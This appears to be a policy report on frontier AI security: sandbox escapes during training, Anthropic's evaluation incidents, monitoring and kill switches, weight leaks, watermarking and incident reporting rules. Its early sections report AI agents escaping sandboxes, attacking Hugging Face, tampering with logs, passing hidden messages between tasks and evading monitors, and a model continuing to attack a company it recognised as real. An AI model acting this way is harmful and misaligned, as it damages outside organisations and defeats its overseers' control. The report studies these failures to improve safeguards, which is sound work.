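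The failure to act on warnings seems worse to me than the unknown flaws, because every complex system has some of those.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on the missed warnings. OpenAI's fixes of 5 and 6 July removed the shared password from new workloads and blocked the known routes, but agents could still use a server with internet access, and they found another way out within a day or so of the restart. OpenAI also hadn't applied its chain-of-thought monitoring to these tests. When it later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system, the first alert came about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This result is encouraging,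 but OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors, so the replay doesn't fairly test how they would handle something new.

### Anthropic's tests with Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that it reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April. All six involved an environment run by Irregular, an outside company that helps Anthropic test its models:

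| Model | Runs | What it did | When the targets looked real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took credentials from a real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data | Recognised this in all four runs and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems | Considered it, then concluded that it was in a simulation |
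| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |

Anthropic's instructions said there was no internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, so the models didn't have to escape from anything. The fictional company that Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack shared its name with a real website, so the agent attacked the real one when it had trouble reaching the simulated target. Mythos 5's package was online for about an hour. One of the 15 systems belonged to a security company that scans new software for malware, and the model used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

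Nobody had checked every route to the internet before the tests began or watched the logs as the tests ran. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the break-ins. The rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, isn't a good estimate of the risk in future tests. Four of the six came from a single scenario, so the rate depends mostly on how many environments are misconfigured.

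Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the models' tendency to behave as the developer intends. This is fair for the open connection but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which carried on after recognising that the company was real. Anthropic also notes that only its newest model stopped by itself, but warns against concluding much from three unplanned cases with different tasks.

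Other outsiders were affected too. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* also names Google among the companies with reports of misbehaving AI.

### The September escape

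On 20 September, an OpenAI research model that was stuck on a search task escaped its environment again, this time during training. OpenAI had misconfigured the service that looks up the network addresses of websites, and the model used the error to send questions to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades OpenAI made after July were insufficient.

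Detection worked much better than in July. The monitoring system flagged the activity within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the run didn't stop automatically, and staff weren't sure whether it should have. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

In August, OpenAI had adopted a rule that, for its most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If this alert counted as one of these, the run should have ended about two hours sooner. The model did little damage in that time, but in July agents needed only two days to get from leaked passwords to administrator rights at Hugging Face, and a more capable model might need far less time.

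### Pauses and new requirements

Both companies stopped some of their work. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), the incidents also led to a temporary halt in training.

OpenAI paused some work on its frontier models twice. After the July attack, it stopped running these models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet, then let workloads resume one at a time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. At that point, its largest planned training run was still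 on hold. After the September escape, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October.

When training resumed, the models no longer had live internet access. OpenAI has built what it calls an "offline world", a large store of saved web pages where agents can practise searching and using websites. Infobae's *OpenAI dejará de entrenar su IA con acceso a internet* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the change on 23 October, two weeks after Anthropic had made a similar one for its most capable models.

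OpenAI now monitors all training and testing in which a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to other AI systems, which read the reasoning and actions in more detail. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors. That is a lot for a company short of chips, but a much smaller loss than stopping its most important research for weeks.

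During the September pause, OpenAI also had teams of its own agents attack the new sandboxes. They escaped from virtual machines, found routes to the internet through internal services that OpenAI had left in place after July, and passed messages between supposedly isolated tasks through shared processor hardware. OpenAI has fixed the flaws, and the agents found new ones much less often as the exercise went on. OpenAI wrote in a summary, quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), that the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from the monitors, which doesn't rule out other routes. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that an earlier pilot review had found a flaw that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards,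 but they hadn't verified the fixes.

In November, OpenAI described a new emergency stop called Control Room. The software that runs a model must get authorization from it before producing output, so stopping a job doesn't depend on the job's cooperation. A stop takes effect within 35 seconds. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* adds that if Control Room fails, it blocks all requests from frontier research until it recovers, and that the monitoring system can trigger a stop without waiting for a person. This last feature matters most, because much of the delay in September came from people deciding what to do, and 35 seconds of extra output is a minor problem by comparison.

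OpenAI wants developers to justify training runs in advance as well. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind that other safety-critical industries use. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the measures it should cover:

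- transcripts in storage that nobody can edit afterwards;
- repeated attacks on the sandbox by versions of the model saved during training;
- monitoring that can alert staff and pause a run automatically.

OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and admits that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or nuclear power. By November, it required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. This seems like progress, although a company that writes and approves its own safety cases has an incentive to find them convincing.

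### Realistic tests and sealed tests

Sealing a sandbox completely would prevent most of these incidents, but it can make a test less informative. Real websites change, require logins and respond to visitors' actions, while a saved page shows only what it contained when it was copied. An agent might do badly in the sealed sandbox but well on the real internet, and its developer would then choose weaker safeguards than the agent needs.

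A developer could keep its usual safeguards on during tests. OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software can reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. But such a test only measures the model with its safeguards, and the developer also needs to know what a stolen copy could do without them. Anthropic accepts that testing without the usual safeguards is safe only if the environment contains the model.

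Realistic simulations make it hard for a model to judge whether a target is real. Testers fill them with convincing details, so a convincing company website is weak evidence that the company exists. Mythos 5 even took the year 2026 on the systems' clocks as proof that it was in a simulation. A developer could train models to stop whenever a target looks real, but they would then also stop in good simulations and appear less capable than they are. Clear instructions about which machines are in scope would probably help more, since the model wouldn't have to guess.

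The case for isolating models during training looks strong. A training run may involve huge numbers of attempts by a model whose behaviour the developer can't yet predict, and OpenAI says that neither training nor most testing needs the live internet. A company would struggle to justify exposing strangers to that risk to make its practice websites more up to date.

A better objection to going further is that physically separating data centres from the internet may not be worth it. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, doubts it would be, partly because research teams would have to work at the data centres. The SL5 draft's secure offices in cities would ease that problem.

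A few tests probably do need real systems, such as checking whether an agent can cope with a website it has never seen. The developer could run those on machines whose owners have agreed to take part, with a short list of permitted addresses and a person watching who can stop the run. The developer should do the sealed tests first, to get some idea of what the model can do before connecting it to anything. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar order for development as a whole, with one safety review before a model leaves the sandbox for employees to use and another before release to customers.

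## Preventing and responding to unauthorised release of weights

After a model passes its safety reviews, the developer usually makes more copies of it. Employees load the weights onto more servers, and some developers send them to outside researchers or customers. Somebody could publish any of these copies without permission, by one of four routes:

| Route | Controls that act on it |
|---|---|
| An employee leaks the weights on purpose | Few people with access, staff vetting, two-person authorisation, logs |
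| An approved recipient passes them on | Hosted access, contracts, individually marked copies |
| Staff publish them by mistake | Separate publishing accounts, a second approval, checks before upload |
| A thief publishes them | Everything that makes theft harder, including egress limits |

Most of these controls do little about the other routes. An egress limit doesn't affect a customer who already has the file, and the threat of being traced doesn't deter an employee who doesn't realise she is uploading weights. The two best-known leaks of language model weights both seem to have happened by the second route, through outsiders who had been given the weights. A developer that never gives weights to outsiders can ignore that route and spend the money elsewhere.

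### LLaMA and Miqu

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who requested access and accepted a noncommercial licence. A week later, a link to the weights of all four models appeared on the message board 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

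The link used BitTorrent, where people who download a file also send pieces of it to each other, so there is no central server to switch off. At two bytes per parameter, the largest model takes up 130 gigabytes, which would take about three hours to download on a 100-megabit connection. Users soon put copies on ordinary websites too, including Hugging Face and GitHub, where programmers share code.

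Meta sent removal requests, and at least one copy on GitHub went offline. The company didn't deny the leak, but it defended its policy of sharing models with researchers. Vice didn't identify the uploader. An approved researcher is the obvious suspect, though Meta also mentioned attempts to get around the approval process.

The second leak began around 28 January 2024, when a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a 70-billion-parameter model on Hugging Face. The model used the same prompt format as those of Mistral, a French AI company, and came close to GPT-4 on one benchmark. Some people guessed that "Miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized" (quantisation is a form of compression).

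Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that he apparently didn't ask for the copy's removal. He commented on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution". By then, another user had produced an uncompressed version.

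Mensch could be relaxed because Mistral already had better models in development and had built this one from Llama 2, which Meta had published for anyone to download. The same response would be reckless for a model that can find unknown flaws in web browsers and write working exploits for them.

### Publishing by mistake

Two accidents at Anthropic became public within a week of each other in March 2026. In the first, a default setting in its content management system made uploaded files public. This exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, including draft announcements of Claude Mythos, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026).

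In the second, staff released a routine update of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that included an internal debugging file. The file pointed to an archive on the company's cloud storage that contained the tool's full source code. Within hours, people had copied the code across GitHub, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). Anthropic blamed human error and said it was introducing measures to prevent a repeat. This was the second such leak in just over a year, which is more worrying than a single mistake because a company should be most alert to an error it has already made.

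Neither accident exposed any weights, but the same sequence of events could. An employee can publish a link to a two-terabyte model as easily as a link to a folder of code. If the storage system then lets anyone download the file, the size of the weights will slow the first download but not prevent it.

### Controls on copying and publishing

Suppose a developer wants 200 outside researchers to study a model that it doesn't intend to publish. It starts by updating its risk assessment's inventory of existing copies. Besides the location and the person responsible, each entry should give the reason for the copy, a deletion date and a hash (a short code calculated from the file's contents).

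Software then searches the company's storage for weight files and compares their hashes with the inventory. A hash changes completely if a single weight changes, so comparing hashes won't identify a compressed or further-trained copy. The software should therefore flag every unexplained large file as well as exact matches.

Next, the developer decides whether the researchers need a copy of the weights. With hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and researchers send requests to those servers. Most researchers can work this way. Those who study a model's inner workings need more access, but the developer can offer tools that run approved experiments and return the results.

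Hosting matters more as the number of recipients grows. If each of the 200 researchers had an independent 1% chance (an invented figure) of leaking the file in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 87%. With ten researchers, it would be about 10%. This is why approving applicants one by one, as Meta did, gives weak protection. Even if every decision is sensible, the developer still relies on everyone in a large group to avoid leaking the file or having it stolen.

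Hosted access has drawbacks. The developer pays for the computing, researchers can't make every change they would like, and users can still try to distil the model. Some customers also refuse to send confidential data to another company's servers. For them, the developer could run the model at the customer's site with confidential computing, despite the gaps in current chips.

When a recipient does get the weights, a contract should limit who can use them, require adequate security, set a deletion date and oblige the recipient to report a suspected leak immediately. A contract can't physically stop anyone, and LLaMA's licence didn't prevent its leak. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report on open-weight models, describes allegations that Meta's models served Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban in the licence. A contract is useful mainly because it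 makes the recipient organisation control its own staff. When an over-enthusiastic employee of a Mistral customer leaked a model, the customer had more power over that employee than Mistral did.

Accidental releases need different controls. An employee's everyday account shouldn't be able to publish anything. Publishing should require a separate account that can read only a release folder, not the main weight store. One person puts files in the folder, and a second checks a list of exactly what it contains before approving the release. An approval screen that shows only "version 2.1" would give the second person little chance of noticing an error.

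Software should check the release before either person can send it. A simple check blocks very large files and known weight formats. It would have missed Anthropic's debugging file, which linked to the archive rather than containing it. A better check rejects any file that isn't on a list of expected files and looks for links to internal storage.

The storage system also has to block unauthorised users, so that a published link does not give them access. Both of Anthropic's accidents depended on files that outsiders could open without permission. Making storage private by default is probably the easiest improvement, since it protects files even when somebody forgets to choose a setting.

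### Marks that identify a copy

A developer can also use a canary trap for weights by hiding a different mark in each recipient's copy. Brown and colleagues, who measured how far thieves could compress a model, also built such a mark and called it the most promising of the three defences they studied.

Their mark holds 128 bits, enough to record when a copy was made and which data centre or server it came from. The researchers added extra bits for correcting errors, then spread the message over randomly chosen weights in one layer of a model. If the message is spread over a million weights, each one shifts by only 0.6% of the layer's standard deviation, a measure of how widely its values vary. No single shift is noticeable, but the developer knows which weights it changed and in which direction, so it can combine the shifts to read the message.

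Further training could erase the mark. To reduce this risk, the researchers calculated the direction in which training on a sample of text would change the weights, and placed the mark at right angles to that direction. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second on one AI chip.

After the marked model was trained on another 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the raw bits had changed, and the software recovered the whole message without an error. This is good evidence that the mark survives light retraining, such as a customer might do to adapt a model to its own documents.

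It is much weaker evidence that the mark would survive a thief's changes to the model. The repair training in the team's own compression experiments used a billion tokens, over 800 times as many. The researchers describe no test of the mark on a compressed copy, and they didn't test deliberate attempts to remove it. They also marked only one layer, assuming that others would behave similarly. Mistral's leaked copy was both compressed and watermarked, but Mensch didn't say whether the mark had helped his company find the source.

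Two recipients who work together can attack such marks more easily. They can compare their copies to find the weights that differ, then average those weights, which halves the strength of each mark. With ten copies, each mark falls to a tenth of its strength. Making part of the mark identical in every copy would help, because averaging doesn't weaken what the copies share, but that part wouldn't show which recipient leaked the model.

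A mark also shows which copy was released but not who released it. If 60 people at a customer could open the file, the developer still needs the customer's logs to find out who took it. The customer may be innocent, because somebody could have broken into its systems. Marks are therefore most useful for narrowing an investigation and for deterring leaks by recipients who know their copy is unique.

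### The first days after a leak

If a developer finds what looks like its model on a file-sharing site, staff first need to confirm that the file is genuine. They download it to an isolated machine, since it could be malware using the model's name, and compare its hash with the one in the inventory.

If nothing matches, they compare the weights with stored checkpoints. Even a compressed or retrained copy is far closer to its original than an independently trained model would be. A company with the original weights could probably have identified the source of Miqu in an afternoon, while the public spent days guessing.

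Meanwhile, other staff close the route by which the weights got out, even if they don't yet know who was responsible. They cancel the relevant accounts, keys and links, suspend transfers of the same model to other recipients, and preserve the logs before anybody restarts or wipes a machine. If a thief published the file, they may still have access to the network, so the leak could be the first visible sign of a larger break-in.

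The developer should send removal requests within hours, although asking a website to remove a file suggests that the file is genuine. GitHub's notice about one copy of LLaMA repeated Meta's description of it as an unauthorised distribution of the company's property, which left little doubt that the copy was real. For a dangerous model, the requests are still worth making because enthusiasts will test the file and find out anyway.

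The developer then has to judge what people can do with the model that they couldn't do before. The OECD's *AI openness* recommends this comparison, which it calls marginal analysis, for deliberate releases. If similar abilities are already widely available, the added risk may be small. The OECD also warns that repeated comparisons can gradually raise tolerance for harm. Each leak adds to what is already available, so the next one looks less serious.

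Staff should test a version of the model without its refusals, because that is what malicious users will run. They should do this before any leak and keep the results on file. Otherwise, the developer will spend the first week after a leak testing the model, when it should be telling people what to prepare for.

Whom the developer should warn depends on what the leaked model can do. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the developer can run it on widely used programs and report the flaws to the companies that maintain those programs. If it could help somebody make a biological weapon, health authorities and companies that sell synthetic DNA need to know. The law may require some of these reports, but a developer shouldn't limit itself to those. In 2023, OpenAI didn't tell the FBI about the breach of its messaging systems, partly because it believed the hacker was a private individual.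 That reasoning doesn't apply to published weights, because anybody could have downloaded them.

Tracing the source of a leak can take longer than the rest of the response. A mark may identify which copy leaked, the inventory shows who was responsible for that copy, and access logs show which accounts opened it and when. Investigators have to check that these records agree before accusing anybody, since a thief could have used an honest employee's account. The developer can confirm the leak and explain what the model can do before the source is found, because the public benefits more from having this information promptly than from learning the culprit's name two months later.

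### Why removal requests can't recall copies

A removal request applies to a particular web page. If 1,000 people have downloaded a model and 99% of them delete it, ten still have it, and any one of them can upload it again.

Microsoft faced this problem with a model whose release it had approved. It published VibeVoice-TTS, which generates realistic speech, on 25 August 2025. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) explains that the company removed the code after finding people using the model in ways it hadn't intended. It announced the removal on 5 September. An outside developer had saved the code about two days before Microsoft deleted it and announced a backup of the code and models on 4 September, according to a project page on PyPI (2025), a registry of Python software.

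Anthropic's response to the Claude Code leak was initially too broad. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times*, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes the removal of more than 8,000 copies and adaptations from GitHub. But according to *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, a post on the law blog IPKat, many of these were legitimate copies of a repository that Anthropic itself had made public. Within hours, the company narrowed its takedown request to one repository and 96 forks (copies that GitHub keeps linked to an original), about 1% of the 8,100 repositories that had gone offline.

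A developer can list every copy, which is slow, or ask for a whole family of linked copies to go, which hits innocent people. GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* explains why the site chose to require a list. Forks often differ from the original in significant ways, so an infringing original doesn't prove that all its forks infringe too. (The DMCA is the American copyright law behind these requests.)

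Modified copies are harder still to remove. One programmer used AI tools to rewrite the Claude Code source in other programming languages, and the result stayed online. The project claims to contain none of Anthropic's code, a claim that IPKat describes as legally untested. Weights are even easier to alter, because compressing or retraining a model changes nearly all of its numbers. It is also unclear whether copyright protects weights, since a training algorithm, rather than a person, produced the numbers.

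Removal of leaked weights is still worth requesting, especially for a very large model. The smallest LLaMA model takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and less with compression, so people could run it on a home computer. A trillion-parameter model compressed to 500 gigabytes needs at least seven AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Most people would have to rent those chips, and a cloud company can refuse to host a model it knows is stolen.

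Removing the main download pages and warning cloud companies could prevent a lot of casual misuse, but would do little to stop a state, or a criminal group that has its own chips.

### Safeguards that stay in the weights

Nobody can recall a leaked model, so a developer might try to make it less dangerous beforehand. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't achieve this, because people can cheaply remove the refusals. In October 2026, CBS News quoted Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, who called such safeguards on open-weight models "effectively meaningless". Users can also weaken these safeguards accidentally. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which ordinary, well-meant retraining damaged a model's safety behaviour, often without standard tests detecting the change.

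Developers can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing the relevant texts from its training data. Refusal training teaches the model not to reveal the knowledge but leaves it in the weights. If the texts are removed, the model never learns what they contain, and an attacker has to teach the model that knowledge.

In *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after filtering out texts that could help somebody create a biological threat from the training data. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training and had no noticeable effect on the models' unrelated abilities.

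To simulate an attack, the researchers then retrained the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models protected by earlier methods, which developers apply after the main training.

The attack needed little computing power. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter per token, so the full attack took about 12 billion billion calculations, which one modern AI chip can do in less than a day. Finding enough text is harder for an attacker. At three-quarters of a word per token, 300 million tokens is 225 million words, or about 2,500 long books on a narrow and dangerous subject. A hobbyist with a leaked model probably couldn't collect that much. A state weapons programme might, but it has its own experts and less need for the model.

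The study found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if somebody put it in the prompt or the model found it with a search tool. This is an important weakness because many current models can search the web and read long documents, so filtering protects best when the missing information is hard to find. A larger model might also work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology it has learned. The test used 6.9 billion parameters, so it can't show whether this would happen in models more than 100 times as large.

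Filtering training data is a poor way to limit a model's hacking ability. A model finds software flaws by understanding code, which also makes it a good programmer, so a developer can't remove much of one ability without damaging the other. Knowledge of biological weapons is easier to filter out, because most users never need detailed information about them.

The wider problem was still unsolved when Casper, O'Brien and colleagues published *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* in March 2026. A developer also has to choose filtering before it trains a model, and it may want an unfiltered version for its own biology research. If that version leaks, the filtering offers no protection. The developer could give outside recipients only the filtered model and keep the unfiltered one in its weight enclave, but it might then have to pay for two training runs.

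## How security claims are tested and reported

Most of what outsiders know about a developer's security comes from the developer. Some of its claims are based on tests in which people tried hard to break in, while others mean only that the company has a policy. The two kinds of claim can look identical in a public report.

### What each test can show

Suppose a developer claims that a criminal gang couldn't copy its model weights. The cheapest test is a vulnerability scan, in which software compares the programs on each machine with a list of known flaws. If the scan finds a flaw, that is clear evidence that somebody forgot an update, but a clean result is much weaker evidence of security, because the scanner can't find unreported flaws and doesn't check machines missing from its inventory. It also doesn't flag an engineer's account that can still read weights he stopped working on a year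 ago.

Hackers hired for a penetration test can combine small weaknesses that a scanner would list separately, such as a guessable password on a machine that stores the key to another. Their main limit is time. Two testers working for three weeks put in 30 working days, compared with about 650 for ten professionals, the size of RAND's OC3 group, over three months and about 25,000 for a 100-person OC4 operation over a year. The developer also decides which systems the testers can attack, and it may exclude the training cluster because an accident there could stop an expensive training run.

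A red-team exercise imitates a whole attack. The testers get a goal, such as reading a particular file in the weight store. Most of the security staff don't know about the exercise, so the developer also learns whether anybody notices the intruders. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes continuous exercises with the security company SpecterOps across OpenAI's corporate, cloud and production systems, but gives no results.

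A red team that gets in shows the developer that at least one route works. A failed attempt is only weak evidence of security, because an attack with a one in three chance of success would still fail three times in a row about 30% of the time. Testers also have to obey the law, so they can't use some methods that a state might, such as threatening an engineer's family.

In a trial of data removal, the developer assumes that the attacker is already inside. Staff put a dummy file as large as a model in the weight enclave and try to get it out by every route they can think of, including portable drives and ordinary-looking answers to customers. If outgoing data is capped at one megabit per second, no more than 10.8 gigabytes should leave in a day, so staff can test the cap in one day instead of waiting the 93 days a terabyte would take. A one-day trial can't show whether anybody would notice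 a thief who takes a hundredth of that daily limit for years. The dummy also needs the same format and labels as real weights, or the monitoring software may ignore it when it would have blocked the real ones.

This is probably the most useful test for weights because it measures the loss the developer is trying to prevent. No developer discussed here has published results from such a test.

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws, and it attracts people with unusual skills. But outsiders can legally test only the systems that the developer opens to them, which rarely include those holding unreleased weights. A developer may also receive no reports for a year because nobody looked, or because somebody found a flaw and sold it elsewhere for more.

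All of these results become outdated quickly because attackers' AI tools keep improving. A system that withstood attacks in January may face much better-equipped attackers by June.

### What a certificate covers

A company with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate has shown an outside auditor that it has a working system for managing security. The company identifies its risks, chooses controls, justifies the ones it leaves out and reviews the results. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. The company decides what the certificate covers, so a certificate for a commercial chatbot may not cover the research cluster where the next model is training.

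A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on a company's controls. In a Type 1 report, the accountants judge whether the controls are suitably designed on a given date. In a Type 2 report, they also test whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months, which is much better evidence. They do this by sampling. Suppose a company granted access 3,000 times in a year and 2% of those grants broke its rules. If the accountants checked 25 grants at random, they would have a 60% chance of finding nothing wrong.

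Neither document shows which attackers the company can stop. ISO/IEC 27001 lets managers accept a risk, so a company could record that it has no adequate defence against foreign intelligence services and still be certified. Certificates therefore help in judging whether a company does the basics reliably, but they are almost no help in telling SL3 from SL4.

OpenAI described its practices as "aligned with" ISO 27001, SOC 2, NIST SP 800-53 and FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services. Any company can call itself aligned without the outside agreement that a certificate requires. OpenAI also mentioned collecting evidence for ISO 27001 and SOC 2, so outsiders probably checked some of its practices, but a reader would need the certificate and its scope to know how much they checked.

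### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7 governments asked the OECD for a way to monitor who applies their voluntary code of conduct. The OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations in ten countries from 19 July to 6 September 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD members*. It launched the full framework in February 2025 and version 2.0 on 28 May 2026. Organisations fill in the questionnaire, and the OECD publishes their answers on its website.

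By 19 November 2026, the OECD's list held 60 reports, 35 of them from that year. Neither Meta nor SpaceXAI appeared on it. More than 50 organisations, including Amazon and the French company Mistral, had pledged to report under the new version, according to the OECD (2026). Neither Amazon nor Mistral had a 2026 report on the list.

The questions about model weights have changed considerably:

| Version | What the OECD asked | Form of the answer |
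|---|---|---|
| 2024 pilot | How secure environments with limited access reduce the risks of "unsanctioned release" and unauthorised access | Free text |
| 2025 | How the organisation protects its most valuable secrets, and what keeps work with weights in a secure environment with limited access | Free text |
| 2.0 (2026) | Which listed security measures the organisation uses | Tick boxes and a free-text description |

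The wording in OECD's *Pilot phase* (2024) came almost directly from Action 6 of the code and required a company to connect its measures to two dangers. The 2025 question in OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* omits the phrase "unsanctioned release", so a company could answer it fully without explaining what would stop an employee from publishing a model.

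OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* lists five measures for protecting sensitive assets: limiting access by role, storing weights in access-controlled environments, using special security hardware where feasible, logging access, and requiring confidentiality agreements. A second list covers insiders, and a third has 15 measures for secure testing, including network isolation, lists of permitted addresses, and resource caps.

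Tick boxes make it easier to see which measures a company doesn't claim to use, but they don't show how well it uses the others. A company could truthfully tick "limit access" whether 40 people or 4,000 can read the weights. A developer could also have ticked "network isolation" in June 2026 because it sincerely believed its sandboxes were sealed. The lists contain no box for a cap on outgoing data. Companies can also skip the boxes and describe their approach in their own words, which again makes them hard to compare.

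### What developers answered

*How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, OECD, September 2025) analyses the first 20 reports. The summary in the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* lists penetration testing, real-time monitoring and zero-trust designs as widely used. Only a few organisations were looking at the security problems that much more capable AI might bring. Participants strongly opposed any ranking of the reports, arguing that it could penalise honesty. Their concern is reasonable, because a company that admits a weakness would rank below one that omits it. But without public comparisons, customers can't identify and reward the companies with better security.

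Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) were more critical in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. They studied 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved. Most answers were general and hard to verify, with few numbers, and most organisations didn't clearly separate what they had done from what they planned to do. Some of the companies under the most public scrutiny gave less detail than smaller ones and relied on links to their own published documents.

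The 2025 answers from OpenAI and Google show how little a careful reader could check:

| Subject | OpenAI | Google | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to unreleased weights | Only for people whose roles require it | Models stay within Google's own infrastructure | Almost nothing |
| Insiders | A dedicated team | A dedicated team and round-the-clock monitoring | Almost nothing |
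| Audits | An independent one at least every year | Routine ones, which can involve outside experts | Certificates, but not usually the findings |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | Yes | Yes | The published rules, and how the company treats a report |

Neither company said how many people could read its weights or which attackers it expected to stop. Google's answer doesn't show whether its monitoring would now catch uploads like Linwei Ding's.

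Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the same questions with a single sentence that refers readers to two sections of the company's Transparency Hub website. This saves work, but Anthropic can change the website at any time, so the report does not preserve what the company claimed in April 2025. A reader who relied only on the questionnaire would also rank Anthropic last of the three for openness, although it has published more than the others about its security controls elsewhere.

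OpenAI also wrote that certain types of testing took place in environments with restricted access, audit logs and security monitoring. Fifteen months later, its agents left their test environments and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's answer may have been accurate at the time, but it was too general to help anyone foresee the problem.

The OECD published newer reports from OpenAI and Anthropic on 2 October 2026. It doesn't review or verify what organisations submit, so the newer answers are no easier to check than the old ones. Bogen and colleagues recommended that companies state which parts of a report were independently audited, who audited them, when, and what the auditors found. Version 2.0 has no security question about this.

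### What the law requires developers to report

Until recently, a developer could largely decide for itself whether to report a security failure. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit group that campaigns on AI risk, found no published framework at Anthropic for reporting serious incidents, although the company had promised to tell the US government when a model needed more than its ASL-2 protections. The European code for AI developers and laws in two American states now set deadlines:

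| Rules | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of weights out of the company | 5 days |
| | A death | 10 days |
| | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
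| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Safety incident | 72 hours |

Under the EU code, the deadline starts when the company learns that its model was involved. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

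SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers. But the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's best model, the company wouldn't have to report it under that heading until someone was harmed. By then, the state would have missed the period when a warning was most useful.

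Whether the Hugging Face attack had to be reported depends on these definitions. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. If it was a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU code, the first report was due by 25 July. Nobody died or was injured, so in California the duty to report would depend on another part of the definition. That part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents tried to tamper with logs, so the state and OpenAI could disagree about whether this part applied.

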